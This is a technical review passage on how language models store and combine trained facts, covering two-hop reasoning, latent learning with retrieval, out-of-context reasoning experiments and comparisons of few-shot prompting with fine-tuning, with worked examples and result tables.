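The patching results are good evidence that a model that fails still contains information it could use under other conditions. Moving a state adds no outside information, and states from unrelated facts helped much less. Moving the entity's state also helped much more than moving the state at a random position.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the best layers knowing the correct answer. A 30-layer network has 900 pairs of layers. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real pairs are not independent, and the scores with unrelated facts suggest that luck plays a much smaller part, provided the researchers chose the layers for that control in the same way. Dai and colleagues describe the patched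 scores as an upper bound.

A more basic problem is that patching moves a temporary state, not the weights that store a fact. A state moved from layer 25 to layer 12 passes through the layers between them a second time. This extra computation could explain the improvement, because the model could find the bridge on the first pass and use it on the second. That fits the layer-order account without requiring the fact to be stored in the wrong place. Moves from early layers need a different explanation because they skip layers instead of repeating them. They might work because the skipped layers would otherwise change the entity's representation into a form that the middle layers could not use.

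The training method is stronger evidence in one respect, because it uses the same relative depths in every model and doesn't depend on knowing the answer. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, applying the loss to other tokens or between two late layers brought little or no benefit. But the method makes the middle state resemble the later one, so it changes both the form and the location of the representation. It also improved accuracy much less than patching, which raised chaining scores about five- to sixfold in the same two Qwen models.

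Balesni and colleagues' layer-by-layer training tested storage location more directly, but it did not enable the model to chain the facts. Because they used different facts and a different model, this result doesn't rule out Dai and colleagues' explanation, but it makes location unlikely to be the only cause. A more decisive test would fine-tune different groups of layers on the same facts and measure both chaining accuracy and the effect of moving states.

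Other evidence suggests that the form in which the model stores the bridge entity matters. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning stores a fact as a word to say, whereas the second step needs it as an entity. It reports that new facts stored as entities combine more often than facts the model already knew. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that out-of-distribution composition worked in artificial tasks when the model was also trained to map each bridge entity to itself. This training resembles the sentences that Ma and colleagues later used against the reversal curse, which also encourage the model to connect an entity as output with the same entity as input.

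*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested transformers that run the same layers twice, which makes every stored fact available for both steps. An ordinary version still answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge, the entity linking the two facts, had never appeared in a two-hop training example. When the researchers passed the bridge to the second run as an input token vector and trained only on the answers, two of three designs answered almost all of these questions correctly. When they trained on every token, as is standard for language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model could still recall both facts.

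## Information learned but not usable without retrieval

In both the reversal curse and the failures on two-hop questions, a model can repeat the facts it trained on but can't use them to answer a kind of question that it never had to answer about them during training. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that both are examples of a general weakness in how networks learn through their weights. As a remedy, they propose retrieving the original training text and putting it in the prompt. They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on invented codes and facts, and with agents that had to find objects in mazes.

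### Latent learning in rats

The term "latent learning" comes from animal psychology, where H. C. Blodgett introduced it in 1929 and E. C. Tolman later developed it. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place, which showed that they had learned its location before they needed it.

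Lampinen and colleagues suggest that animals can do this partly through episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. The biological evidence is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impaired latent learning in some studies but not in others.

### Trained and untrained questions

Let $x$ be a piece of text, $t$ a question about it and $f(x,t)$ the correct answer. The model trains on the sequence $[x, t, f(x,t)]$. Before averaging over tokens, its loss is

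$$-\log p(x) - \log p(t\mid x) - \log p\bigl(f(x,t)\mid x,t\bigr).$$

Now take another question, $t'$, which the same text also answers. The model has learned to answer questions like $t'$ from other examples, but has never seen $t'$ together with $x$. At test time it receives $t'$ with a different context $x'$, which may be empty. To succeed, it has to give a high value to

$$p\bigl(f(x,t')\mid x',t'\bigr),$$

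which does not appear in the loss. Training on $x$ can raise this probability only indirectly, and Lampinen and colleagues claim that it usually doesn't. With Plato and Aristotle, they predict:

| Text before the answer | In symbols | Correct answer | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | $x, t$ | Aristotle | Success |
| Who did Plato teach? | $x', t$ | Aristotle | Success |
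| Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | $x, t'$ | Plato | Success |
| Who taught Aristotle? | $x', t'$ | Plato | Failure |

A model that can name Plato's student from memory has stored the fact. If it can also name Aristotle's teacher when the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" is in its prompt, it can reverse the fact. The claim is that a model can have both abilities and still fail to name Aristotle's teacher from memory. Retrieval would help by putting the sentence back in the prompt, where the model can already reverse it.

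Lampinen and colleagues call this a sketch because ordinary text does not divide neatly into information, questions and answers. They also accept that weights support many other kinds of generalization. For example, a model that learns a task will often do it well on new inputs that contain the information it needs.

### The codebook experiment

The clearest test uses 4,096 invented codebooks. Each codebook maps the same 40 input symbols to outputs drawn from a set of 128 symbols. For every codebook, the training set contains one document with its definition, 64 with a message and its encoding, and 64 with the definition followed by a message and its encoding. Every document starts with the codebook's identifier.

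For some codebooks, the researchers kept some entries out of all the training messages. Suppose codebook 812 turns A into k, B into z and C into m. The definition lists all three pairs, but the training messages for this codebook contain only A and B. The model still practises encoding C in other codebooks. In the test, the model must encode a message made up entirely of held-out symbols, given only the codebook's identifier.

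The model could recite the definition, including the entry for C. It could encode C when the definition was in the prompt, and it could encode new messages from memory when they were made of A and B. But it scored close to zero when it had to encode C from memory.

This result extends the earlier findings on reversals to a case where the order of the information stays the same. The definition gives C before m, and encoding also goes from C to m. The model had learned to produce m when reciting the definition, but this did not carry over to a different task, encoding a message.

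The reversal experiment used 20,000 facts built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The researchers trained the model on all the facts and 19,800 of their reversals, then tested it on the remaining 200 reversals. In an eighth of the training examples, a fact and its reversal appeared together, so the model could learn to reverse statements in context. It learned to do this and recalled the 200 test facts in their original direction, but it almost never produced their reversals. Wang and Sun had more success with a similar design when names were single tokens and training ran for up to 3 million steps, so the failure may depend on the length of training and other details.

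### Oracle retrieval

To test the remedy, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model "oracle retrieval", which uses knowledge a real system wouldn't have, in this case which training documents are relevant. In both training and testing, they placed three to seven documents before each example, including at least one relevant document and usually some irrelevant ones chosen at random. The training loss excluded the retrieved text, so the models with and without retrieval had to predict the same number of tokens.

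With retrieval, the model did very well on both the held-out codebook entries and the held-out reversals. The researchers then tested whether retrieval might help only because it adds text to each training batch, or because surrounding each example with varied text leads the model to store facts more robustly. A model without retrieval did not improve when they gave it much larger batches, even though it trained on all the extra tokens. When they retrieved only irrelevant documents in the reversal experiment, the model failed the test again and did slightly worse on facts in their original direction.

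### Facts with related cues, and mazes

Retrieval helped much less on the larger version of the semantic hierarchy. The models with and without retrieval both did worse when associations between related facts were less useful. The advantage of retrieval was clearer in that case but still modest.

The maze experiments are closer to the original studies of rats. Each maze was a grid of small rooms with 20 objects, and the agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. During training, 15 of the objects served as goals. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them until the test.

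The researchers trained one group of agents by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes that it saw as images, and another to imitate the best possible moves in 100 mazes that it saw as text. Retrieval gave the agent records of earlier journeys through the same maze. This considerably improved performance on the five new goals in both groups, but the agents still reached these goals much less often than the ones they had trained on. Agents without retrieval also reached the new goals sometimes, because they could find an object by wandering around.

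Retrieval helped less in mazes than with codes, possibly because reaching a new goal requires a long series of correct moves. The reinforcement-learning agents were also at a disadvantage because they retrieved stored internal states rather than the original observations, and their weights had changed since they stored those states. When the researchers reduced the number of mazes from 3,072 to 100, these agents did poorly on new goals even with retrieval.

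### Learning to use retrieved text

Having the right document in the prompt was not enough without suitable training examples. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that contained both a fact and its reversal, the model with oracle retrieval scored only about 12% on held-out reversals. On the codebooks, removing the documents with both a definition and a message reduced accuracy on held-out entries to about 6%. Both models still did well on the kinds of question they had trained on. Reinforcement-learning agents showed the same pattern when each training episode had one goal instead of five in the same maze, so they had no chance to use what they had seen on the way to an earlier goal.

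This is surprising because these models were trained with relevant documents in context, so they could have learned to use them. One possible reason is that models learn this more easily from a document that contains both a definition and a message, since the information is near the task with no irrelevant documents in between. Lampinen and colleagues think a lack of such examples may also explain why retrieval helped only a little on the hierarchy. This explanation agrees with the experiments on unseen combinations of features, where the training tasks determined how transformers used their prompts.

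### What an oracle leaves out

Oracle retrieval shows what a model can do with the right document, but a real system also has to find that document. This would be easy in the codebook task, because the identifier in the question also appears in the definition. Reversals would be harder, because on average about 40 of the 20,000 facts mention each entity, so a search for its name would return many facts about other relations. Two-hop questions are harder still. A question about where Russ's spouse was born does not contain the name Hay, so the system would have to find the document about the marriage before it could search for Hay's birthplace.

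The oracle's irrelevant documents were also easy to ignore because the researchers chose them at random, whereas a real search tends to return documents that resemble the right one. Even in the mazes, the researchers had to restrict retrieval for the imitation agents to journeys that started close to the agent's current position. Retrieval also lengthened the text the model had to process, from 256 to 2,048 tokens for the codebooks.

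Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested a real search method on grammar. Language models are worse at recognizing correct grammar when a sentence contains rare words. Liu and Kim gave two versions of GPT-2 a store of training examples, each consisting of the model's internal state at one point in a text and the token that came next. When the model processes a new sentence, the system finds the stored states closest to its current one and combines their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

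$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's prediction, $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is the prediction from the stored examples, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.02 and the stored examples give it 0.8, the result is 0.215.

The models had to give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the larger model, with 1.5 billion weights:

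| Type of sentence | Common words, without → with retrieval | Rare words, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 96% → 95% | 71% → 83% |
| Wh-questions | 93% → 93% | 69% → 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% → 95% | 41% → 70% |

Retrieval reduced the gap between common and rare words but did not close it. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, and searching by meaning alone mostly gave no improvement or made the results worse. For sentences with rare words, randomly chosen examples with the right grammatical structure worked better than similar examples without it.

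Liu and Kim's method, which they present as a form of episodic memory, only partly tests Lampinen and colleagues' proposal. The method adjusts the probability of the next token without putting the retrieved text in the prompt, so the model can't draw new inferences from that text. It would be unlikely to help with a reversal, because the store would contain no example in which "Plato" follows a question about Aristotle's teacher.

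A system can also learn how to search. *CLaRa* (2025) compresses documents into short vectors and trains the search and the answering together, using only the ordinary loss on the answer, so nobody has to label which documents are relevant. For the question "Which city hosted the first modern Olympic Games?", the trained search ranks documents that mention "Athens 1896" higher, although those words are not in the question. This might help with two-hop questions, where the document needed for the second step may share few words with the question.

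### Whether retrieval is necessary

A model can also learn reversals without retrieval if the training objective changes, as the work on the reversal curse showed. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated their test with the same 1,000 entities and 200 held-out reversals. A transformer trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides answered every held-out reversal correctly, and a left-to-right model trained with partly blanked copies scored 99.5%. Accuracy again fell to 0% when the researchers never blanked out the answer.

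These results show that reversals don't always require retrieval, and they fit the claim that weights store what the model had to predict. Blanking out different parts of a sentence gives the model practice at answering more of the questions someone might later ask. It is less clear that this would solve the codebook problem, because the definition already trains the model to produce each output after its input.

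*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that even filling in blanks does not directly train the reversed question, because recovering A from "___ is B" is a different task from recovering it from "B is ___". In the one-layer model it analyses, the same weights store the link between A and B for both orders, and word order affects only where the model attends, so learning one order helps with the other. This is hard to reconcile with Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store the two directions separately, although the two papers studied different models.

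### Failures of storage and failures of recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that large models have stored most facts but often can't recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they did not know 25–33% of them.

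The strict definition of knowledge accounts for some of this gap. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. Even so, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

The models were also worse at reversed questions than direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they chose it from a list. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. However, a list lets the model use the fact in the direction it learned. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and one option is Oasis, the model can recall where Oasis first played. A correct choice therefore does not show that the model had stored the reversed fact.

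A model can also retrieve information from its own weights by writing it out as it reasons. A model that recited the definition of codebook 812 before encoding a message would have the entry for C in its context. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to do something similar with facts, which worked better on syllogisms than on direct reversals. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also improved the recall of stored facts. After training, one 20-billion-weight model's reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the model sometimes simply seemed to guess better, so better recall may not always come from a more thorough search of memory.

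Training can also teach a model to use stored facts in a new format. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial texts about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which required it to work out from the examples which attribute to give. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it also succeeded with the other half.

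This seems to conflict with the codebook result, where practice with some entries did not help with the rest. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. The codebooks contain 163,840 entries, while Vasudeva and colleagues used 2,048 facts about their subjects. The codebook definitions are fixed lists, whereas the facts about the subjects appeared in constantly changing wording, which may have made them easier to use outside their original format.

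## Inferring an unstated fact from scattered training documents

A model can learn an unstated fact in training if knowing it would help predict the training text. Knowing a reversed fact or a held-out codebook entry gives no such help. Suppose thousands of documents each give the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. A model that identifies the unnamed city can predict all of these distances. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found that fine-tuned models could often name the city, although no training document did, whereas models given such documents in the prompt did no better than a baseline. Drawing an inference at test time from facts that appeared only in the training data is called out-of-context reasoning.

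### The unnamed city

In one run, "City 50337" stood for Paris. Two of the example documents put it 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. Suppose that a third puts it 6,000 km from Kinshasa. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it to the nearest 100, so the true distance should be within 250 km of the stated one. These are the approximate true distances for four candidates:

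| | Sydney | Santiago | Kinshasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated for City 50337 | 16,900 | 11,800 | 6,000 |
| Paris | 16,960 | 11,650 | 6,050 |
| London | 16,990 | 11,670 | 6,380 |
| Madrid | 17,680 | 10,700 | 5,340 |
| Berlin | 16,090 | 12,520 | 6,320 |

The distance from Sydney rules out Madrid and Berlin. London fits the first two distances about as well as Paris does, and only the distance from Kinshasa rules London out.

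Each distance appeared in a separate fine-tuning document. The training set had 25,225 documents, about 5,000 for each of five unnamed cities, and the model was trained on each document once. Some documents gave a compass direction instead of a distance. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unnamed one, so the model couldn't just rely on the names of nearby cities.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They correctly named the city the code stood for 56% of the time. When the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right local food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. They answered without written reasoning. To check that the models weren't just biased towards answering "Paris", Treutlein and colleagues measured how often they gave the same answer for the other codes.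 The models clearly beat this baseline.

The choice of cities helped the models answer correctly. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only famous cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The models' answers reflected both the distances and a strong prior toward well-known cities.

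### Coins, functions and hidden bits

The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Each training document | After fine-tuning | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction | Named the city 56% of the time | No better than baseline |
| Coins | One coin flip | Knew which way a coin leaned, but not whether it was fair | Essentially failed |
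| Functions | Usually one input and output | Defined most of the simple functions | Above baseline, and better than fine-tuning on composition |
| Mixture of functions | Three input–output pairs from one of two unnamed functions | Above baseline but poor | Above baseline but worse than fine-tuning |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | 80% probability on the right values | Mostly no better than baseline |

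In the coin task, some models trained on a coin that landed heads 70% of the time and others on one that did so 80% of the time. A rough calculation shows how many flips it takes to tell the two apart. After $n$ flips, the share of heads varies by about $\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25/n} = 0.433/\sqrt{n}$, and the halfway point, 0.75, is 0.05 from either value. To be right 90% of the time, the 0.05 has to be 1.28 times the variation:

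$$\frac{0.05\sqrt{n}}{0.433} = 1.28 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 123.$$

Treutlein and colleagues calculated an exact minimum of 122. All the models preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. By comparing these preferences, the researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore retained information from over a hundred separate documents, though they could not report it accurately.

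Results varied by function. The model defined $x-1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define $x+5$, often answering $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. It could define functions with large constants, such as $x+883$, which probably appeared rarely in pretraining. It could also find an input that would produce a given output, although it had been trained only to produce outputs from inputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because functions are simple rules, and the model already learned to invert such rules in pretraining.

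GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers gave it. They left out the functions task because of the cost. Llama 3 models also learned the parity values.

### How fair the in-context comparison was

The prompted model had at most 200 examples, whereas the fine-tuned one had up to 32,000 relevant to a single question. This difference is less unfair than it looks, because on several tasks 200 examples contain enough information to answer the question. Three distances were enough to single out Paris among the four candidates above. In the parity task, eight independent equations determine the eight hidden values. In the coin task, 200 flips are enough to choose correctly between 0.7 and 0.8 about 95% of the time. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 also improved the prompted model's results little or not at all, and made them worse on the mixture task.

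The ban on written reasoning probably mattered more. It applied to both methods but hurt the prompted model more. Fine-tuning on the distances involved almost 800 updates to the weights, each building on the previous ones. The prompted model had to do all its computation while reading the prompt and producing its answer. For the parity task, it would have had to solve a system of equations without writing down any steps. A model that can reason in writing might do much better, but Treutlein and colleagues leave that test to future work.

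They also chose the tasks to show off out-of-context reasoning and did not optimize the prompts. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 with the distances in its prompt, but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning generalizes better from the same information, and Treutlein and colleagues say they don't expect this to hold in general. It is more useful as a control. A fine-tuned model might recall some training examples when it reads the question and work out the city from them. But GPT-3.5 couldn't work out the city even with the examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model most likely inferred it during training.

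### Why many examples can do what one fact cannot

Suppose that the model represents "City 50337" by a vector $v$. Training on document $i$ pushes $v$ in the direction that makes that document more predictable. Part of the push, $g$, is common to all the documents, and the rest, $\varepsilon_i$, depends on the particular distance and wording. After $n$ small steps, the total change is roughly

$$\Delta v = \eta\Bigl(n\,g + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\Bigr).$$

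If the individual parts are independent and of typical size $\sigma$, their sum grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while the common part grows as $n$. The ratio of the common part to the summed individual parts is $\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert/\sigma$. If the individual part is ten times as large as the common part, the model learns almost nothing from a single document, but after 5,000 documents the common part is about seven times as large as the summed individual parts. A vector close to that of Paris predicts all the distances well, so the common part should move $v$ towards a vector that works like the one for "Paris". The model can then apply its existing knowledge about food and countries to it.

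Repeating a single fact doesn't help with its reversal in this way. Each training step leaves the score of the reversed statement almost unchanged, and these small changes don't add up to a useful one, however many documents state the fact in the same order.

This account is a simplification, but Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar inside Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned the model on several tasks, including the location and function tasks, using a low-rank adapter on one layer. They then measured what the adapter added to the layer's output at 40 positions in two texts, one of which was unrelated to the task. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the model's activations in one direction. When they trained such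 a vector directly and added it wherever the codename appeared, the model could also answer the new questions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single steering vector also reproduces fine-tuned behaviour in tests of whether models can describe their own tendencies.

Wang and colleagues propose that training finds a direction the model already uses for the hidden concept, but some of their results complicate this. The learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activations for the real city and for its codename. Training again from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector, so several directions must produce the same behaviour. The inference also depended on how many layers had adapters. Adapters on all the layers almost completely failed on the new questions about locations and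 functions, and the researchers think that adapters on one layer did better because they were less prone to overfitting.

### From a description to behaviour

The opposite problem is to act on a fact that the documents state outright. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, but the training data contained no examples of its answers. They then asked the models in English how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather.

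GPT-3 with 175 billion weights scored 2% across the seven chatbots before fine-tuning. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, which the researchers attribute to noise in the scoring. With 300 paraphrases instead of identical copies, it scored 17%. Adding worked examples for three other chatbots raised the score to about 37%, but such examples did not help without paraphrases.

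The equation for $\Delta v$ suggests why paraphrases matter. Identical copies have the same $\varepsilon_i$, so the part of the update that depends on wording grows as fast as the part that depends on meaning. When the wording varies, the part that depends on it tends to cancel out. Berglund and colleagues did not test this kind of explanation.

Even small models could recite the descriptions but often failed to follow them. On the standard test prompt, the largest GPT-3 model failed to imitate Pangolin, never answering in German. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker, which required combining two documents, the best overall score was 9%. All the models did better with the description in the prompt, and for GPT-3 this advantage was larger at 175 billion weights than at 6.7 billion. The prompts also included examples of following other instructions, which may have helped.

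A weak tendency can still have large effects if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues took Llama 7B models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin and used reinforcement learning to reward them for writing film reviews with a positive tone. Answering in German earned a reward ten times as large. After 500 steps, the models answered in German 88% of the time. Models that had not been trained on the descriptions did not find the larger reward.

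Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested whether stated facts could outweigh a pattern in the examples. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant always refused medical advice, along with statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. No conversation mentioned those body parts, and each statement came in 200 phrasings. The log-odds of starting a reply with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" rose by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). This would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.8%, though the paper gives 3%.

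In the second task, models wrote profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men, but separate statements claimed that nearly all teachers in a particular country, such as Italy, were women. The statements raised the log-odds that a teacher was a woman by between 0.18 and 0.52 in four sizes of GPT-3, by 1.46 in Llama 2 7B and by 0.99 in the 13B version. Starting from 20% women, an increase of 0.52 gives about 30% and an increase of 1.46 gives about 52%. A model that fully followed the statements would make about 90% of the teachers women.

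Most of the effect on GPT-3 175B remained when the statements did not use the words "male" and "female" (0.35), and some remained when the test named a capital city instead of the country (0.31), so simple word matching can't explain all of it. Unlike Berglund and colleagues, Meinke and Evans found that the effect increased only slightly with model size. Meinke and Evans also gave their models demonstrations that contradicted the statements, which makes the task harder than following a description that nothing contradicts.

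### When the inference is false

The same ability can produce conclusions that don't follow. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people. The data gave one fact about every person, such as the city they live in. For 20% of the people, it also gave a second fact, such as the language they speak, and people in the same city always spoke the same language. The models had to supply the second fact for everyone else. In other versions, the pairing was wrong or arbitrary, such as a sport paired with a kind of music.

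The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. Five of the candidates are of the right type, such as languages, so a model that ranked those five first but in random order would average 2. With the real pairing of cities and languages, all five models scored between 0 and 0.13. With the arbitrary and wrong pairings, scores ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, and 17 of the 20 were below 2, so the models had learned most of these associations too, sometimes from only four people per pairing. Qwen 2 7B did not learn the wrong pairing of cities with languages, scoring 4.55.

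Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which is a little harsh because the pairing had no exceptions in the training data and a person might have guessed the same. But ordinary training data also contain accidental regularities, and the experiment shows that fine-tuning readily extends them to new cases.

Their explanation is that gradient descent, when it trains two matrices that are multiplied together, favours a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. A two-by-two example gives the idea. The rows are Alice and Raul, and the columns are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". The data give every entry except whether Raul speaks French:

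$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert M\rVert_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\lvert x-1\rvert}.$$

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, so a learner that minimizes it infers that Raul speaks French. A learner that minimizes the sum of squared entries, $3+x^2$, would set $x=0$ and infer nothing. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java", because it doesn't depend on whether one fact causes the other.

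In experiments, a one-layer transformer made the inference when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when the researchers merged them into one. According to their analysis, whether the model makes the inference depends only on the share of people for whom both facts appear in the training data. The theory covers a far simpler network than the five language models, but it accounts for both the correct and the false inferences those models made.

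## Few-shot prompting and few-shot fine-tuning on language benchmarks

Both methods can also use labelled examples to teach a model a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about which works better. When Mosbach and colleagues compared the methods using the same models and 16 examples, fine-tuning usually matched or beat prompting on a test designed to expose reliance on shortcuts. Prompting did better in some later experiments, where the tasks had dozens of possible labels or contained a hidden pattern.

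### GPT-3 and T-Few

GPT-3 made prompting a serious alternative to fine-tuning. Its developers, Brown and colleagues (2020), put solved examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new item. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a word puzzle in which the prompt includes "asinoc = casino" and "yfrogg = froggy", and the model has to turn "astedro" into "roasted".

According to Mosbach and colleagues, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as fine-tuned models on question answering but much worse on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The fine-tuned models were smaller but had trained on full datasets, so the two approaches differed in model and amount of data as well as method.

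In 2022, Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning was better even with few examples. Their method, T-Few, uses the 11-billion-weight model T0 and trains only a small set of vectors. Each vector $l$ rescales some of the network's activations $x$, number by number:

$$x \leftarrow l \odot x.$$

The vectors multiply the keys and values in attention and the activations in the layers between attention steps. Every entry starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The vectors for one task take up 4.2 megabytes. Of the lightweight methods tested on a smaller version of T0, including low-rank adapters, only this one beat full fine-tuning.

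T-Few also trains the model to avoid wrong answers. For each token $\hat y_t$ of a wrong answer to question $x$, it adds a loss of

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\bigr),$$

which is about 0.69 if the model gives the token a probability of 0.5 and about 0.02 if the probability is 0.02. Another added loss rewards the model for ranking the right answer above the wrong ones after correcting for length. Together they raised the smaller model's accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3% when the researchers trained all its weights.

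T-Few's lead of 5.8 points over GPT-3 is weak evidence for comparing the two methods, since T0 had already matched GPT-3 without any examples. The added losses also give fine-tuning more information, because they use the wrong answers to each training question, while the prompts contained only the right ones. Liu and colleagues tried prompting T0 with examples, but it did worse than with none, possibly because its developers had trained it to follow instructions without examples.

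T-Few also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each. It scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for people. This again compares different models, but the test labels were hidden, so the researchers could not tune the method on them.

### What a word-overlap shortcut looks like

A model can score well on ordinary test items by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Awadalla and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested for this weakness using question-answering data that differed from the training data. According to Mosbach and colleagues' description of the results, prompted models were more robust than fine-tuned ones, and making the fine-tuned models larger helped little. The fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion weights and trained for two to five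 epochs, so the experiment could not show how larger or more fully trained models would perform.

HANS, the dataset that Mosbach and colleagues used for inference, targets one particular shortcut. Suppose that a model answers "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. These pairs show how the shortcut can work on ordinary items and then fail:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Shortcut's answer |
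|---|---|---|---|
| A man is playing a guitar on a stage | A man is playing a guitar | Yes | Yes |
| A man is playing a guitar on a stage | A woman is asleep | No | No |
| The judge thanked the lawyer | The lawyer thanked the judge | No | Yes |

Training on only the first two kinds of pair does not push the model to use word order rather than shared words. In the part of HANS that Mosbach and colleagues used, the second sentence always reuses words from the first, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. A model that relies on shared words therefore scores 50%, the same as one that answers "yes" to every item. Researchers also need the model's score on ordinary items to tell whether it learned the shortcut or failed to learn anything.

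### The same models and the same number of examples

Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. For natural language inference, they took examples from MNLI or RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind. They removed MNLI's "neutral" pairs so that both datasets had two possible answers. The third dataset, QQP, contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. Its harder counterpart, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with similar words in a different order.

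Each set of 16 examples had equal numbers of both answers. Fine-tuning used the model's existing predictions for "Yes" and "No" instead of adding a new output layer, which kept the two methods as similar as possible. A batch could hold 32 examples, so each pass through the 16 examples took at most one update, and training took at most 40 updates.

On ordinary inference items, fine-tuning scored 3 to 8 points higher than prompting in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. In the larger models, the two methods scored about the same on RTE, and prompting scored up to 6 points higher on MNLI.

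The results on HANS depended on model size and on how the researchers chose the checkpoint. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than prompting with the same model. A negative number means prompting scored higher.

| Model size | RTE, checkpoint chosen on ordinary items | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on ordinary items | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
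| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, however Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint. At 30 billion, it was better only when they chose the checkpoint using HANS. They conclude that fine-tuning the largest model worked better on both ordinary and out-of-distribution items, but these averages for 16 examples don't fully support that.

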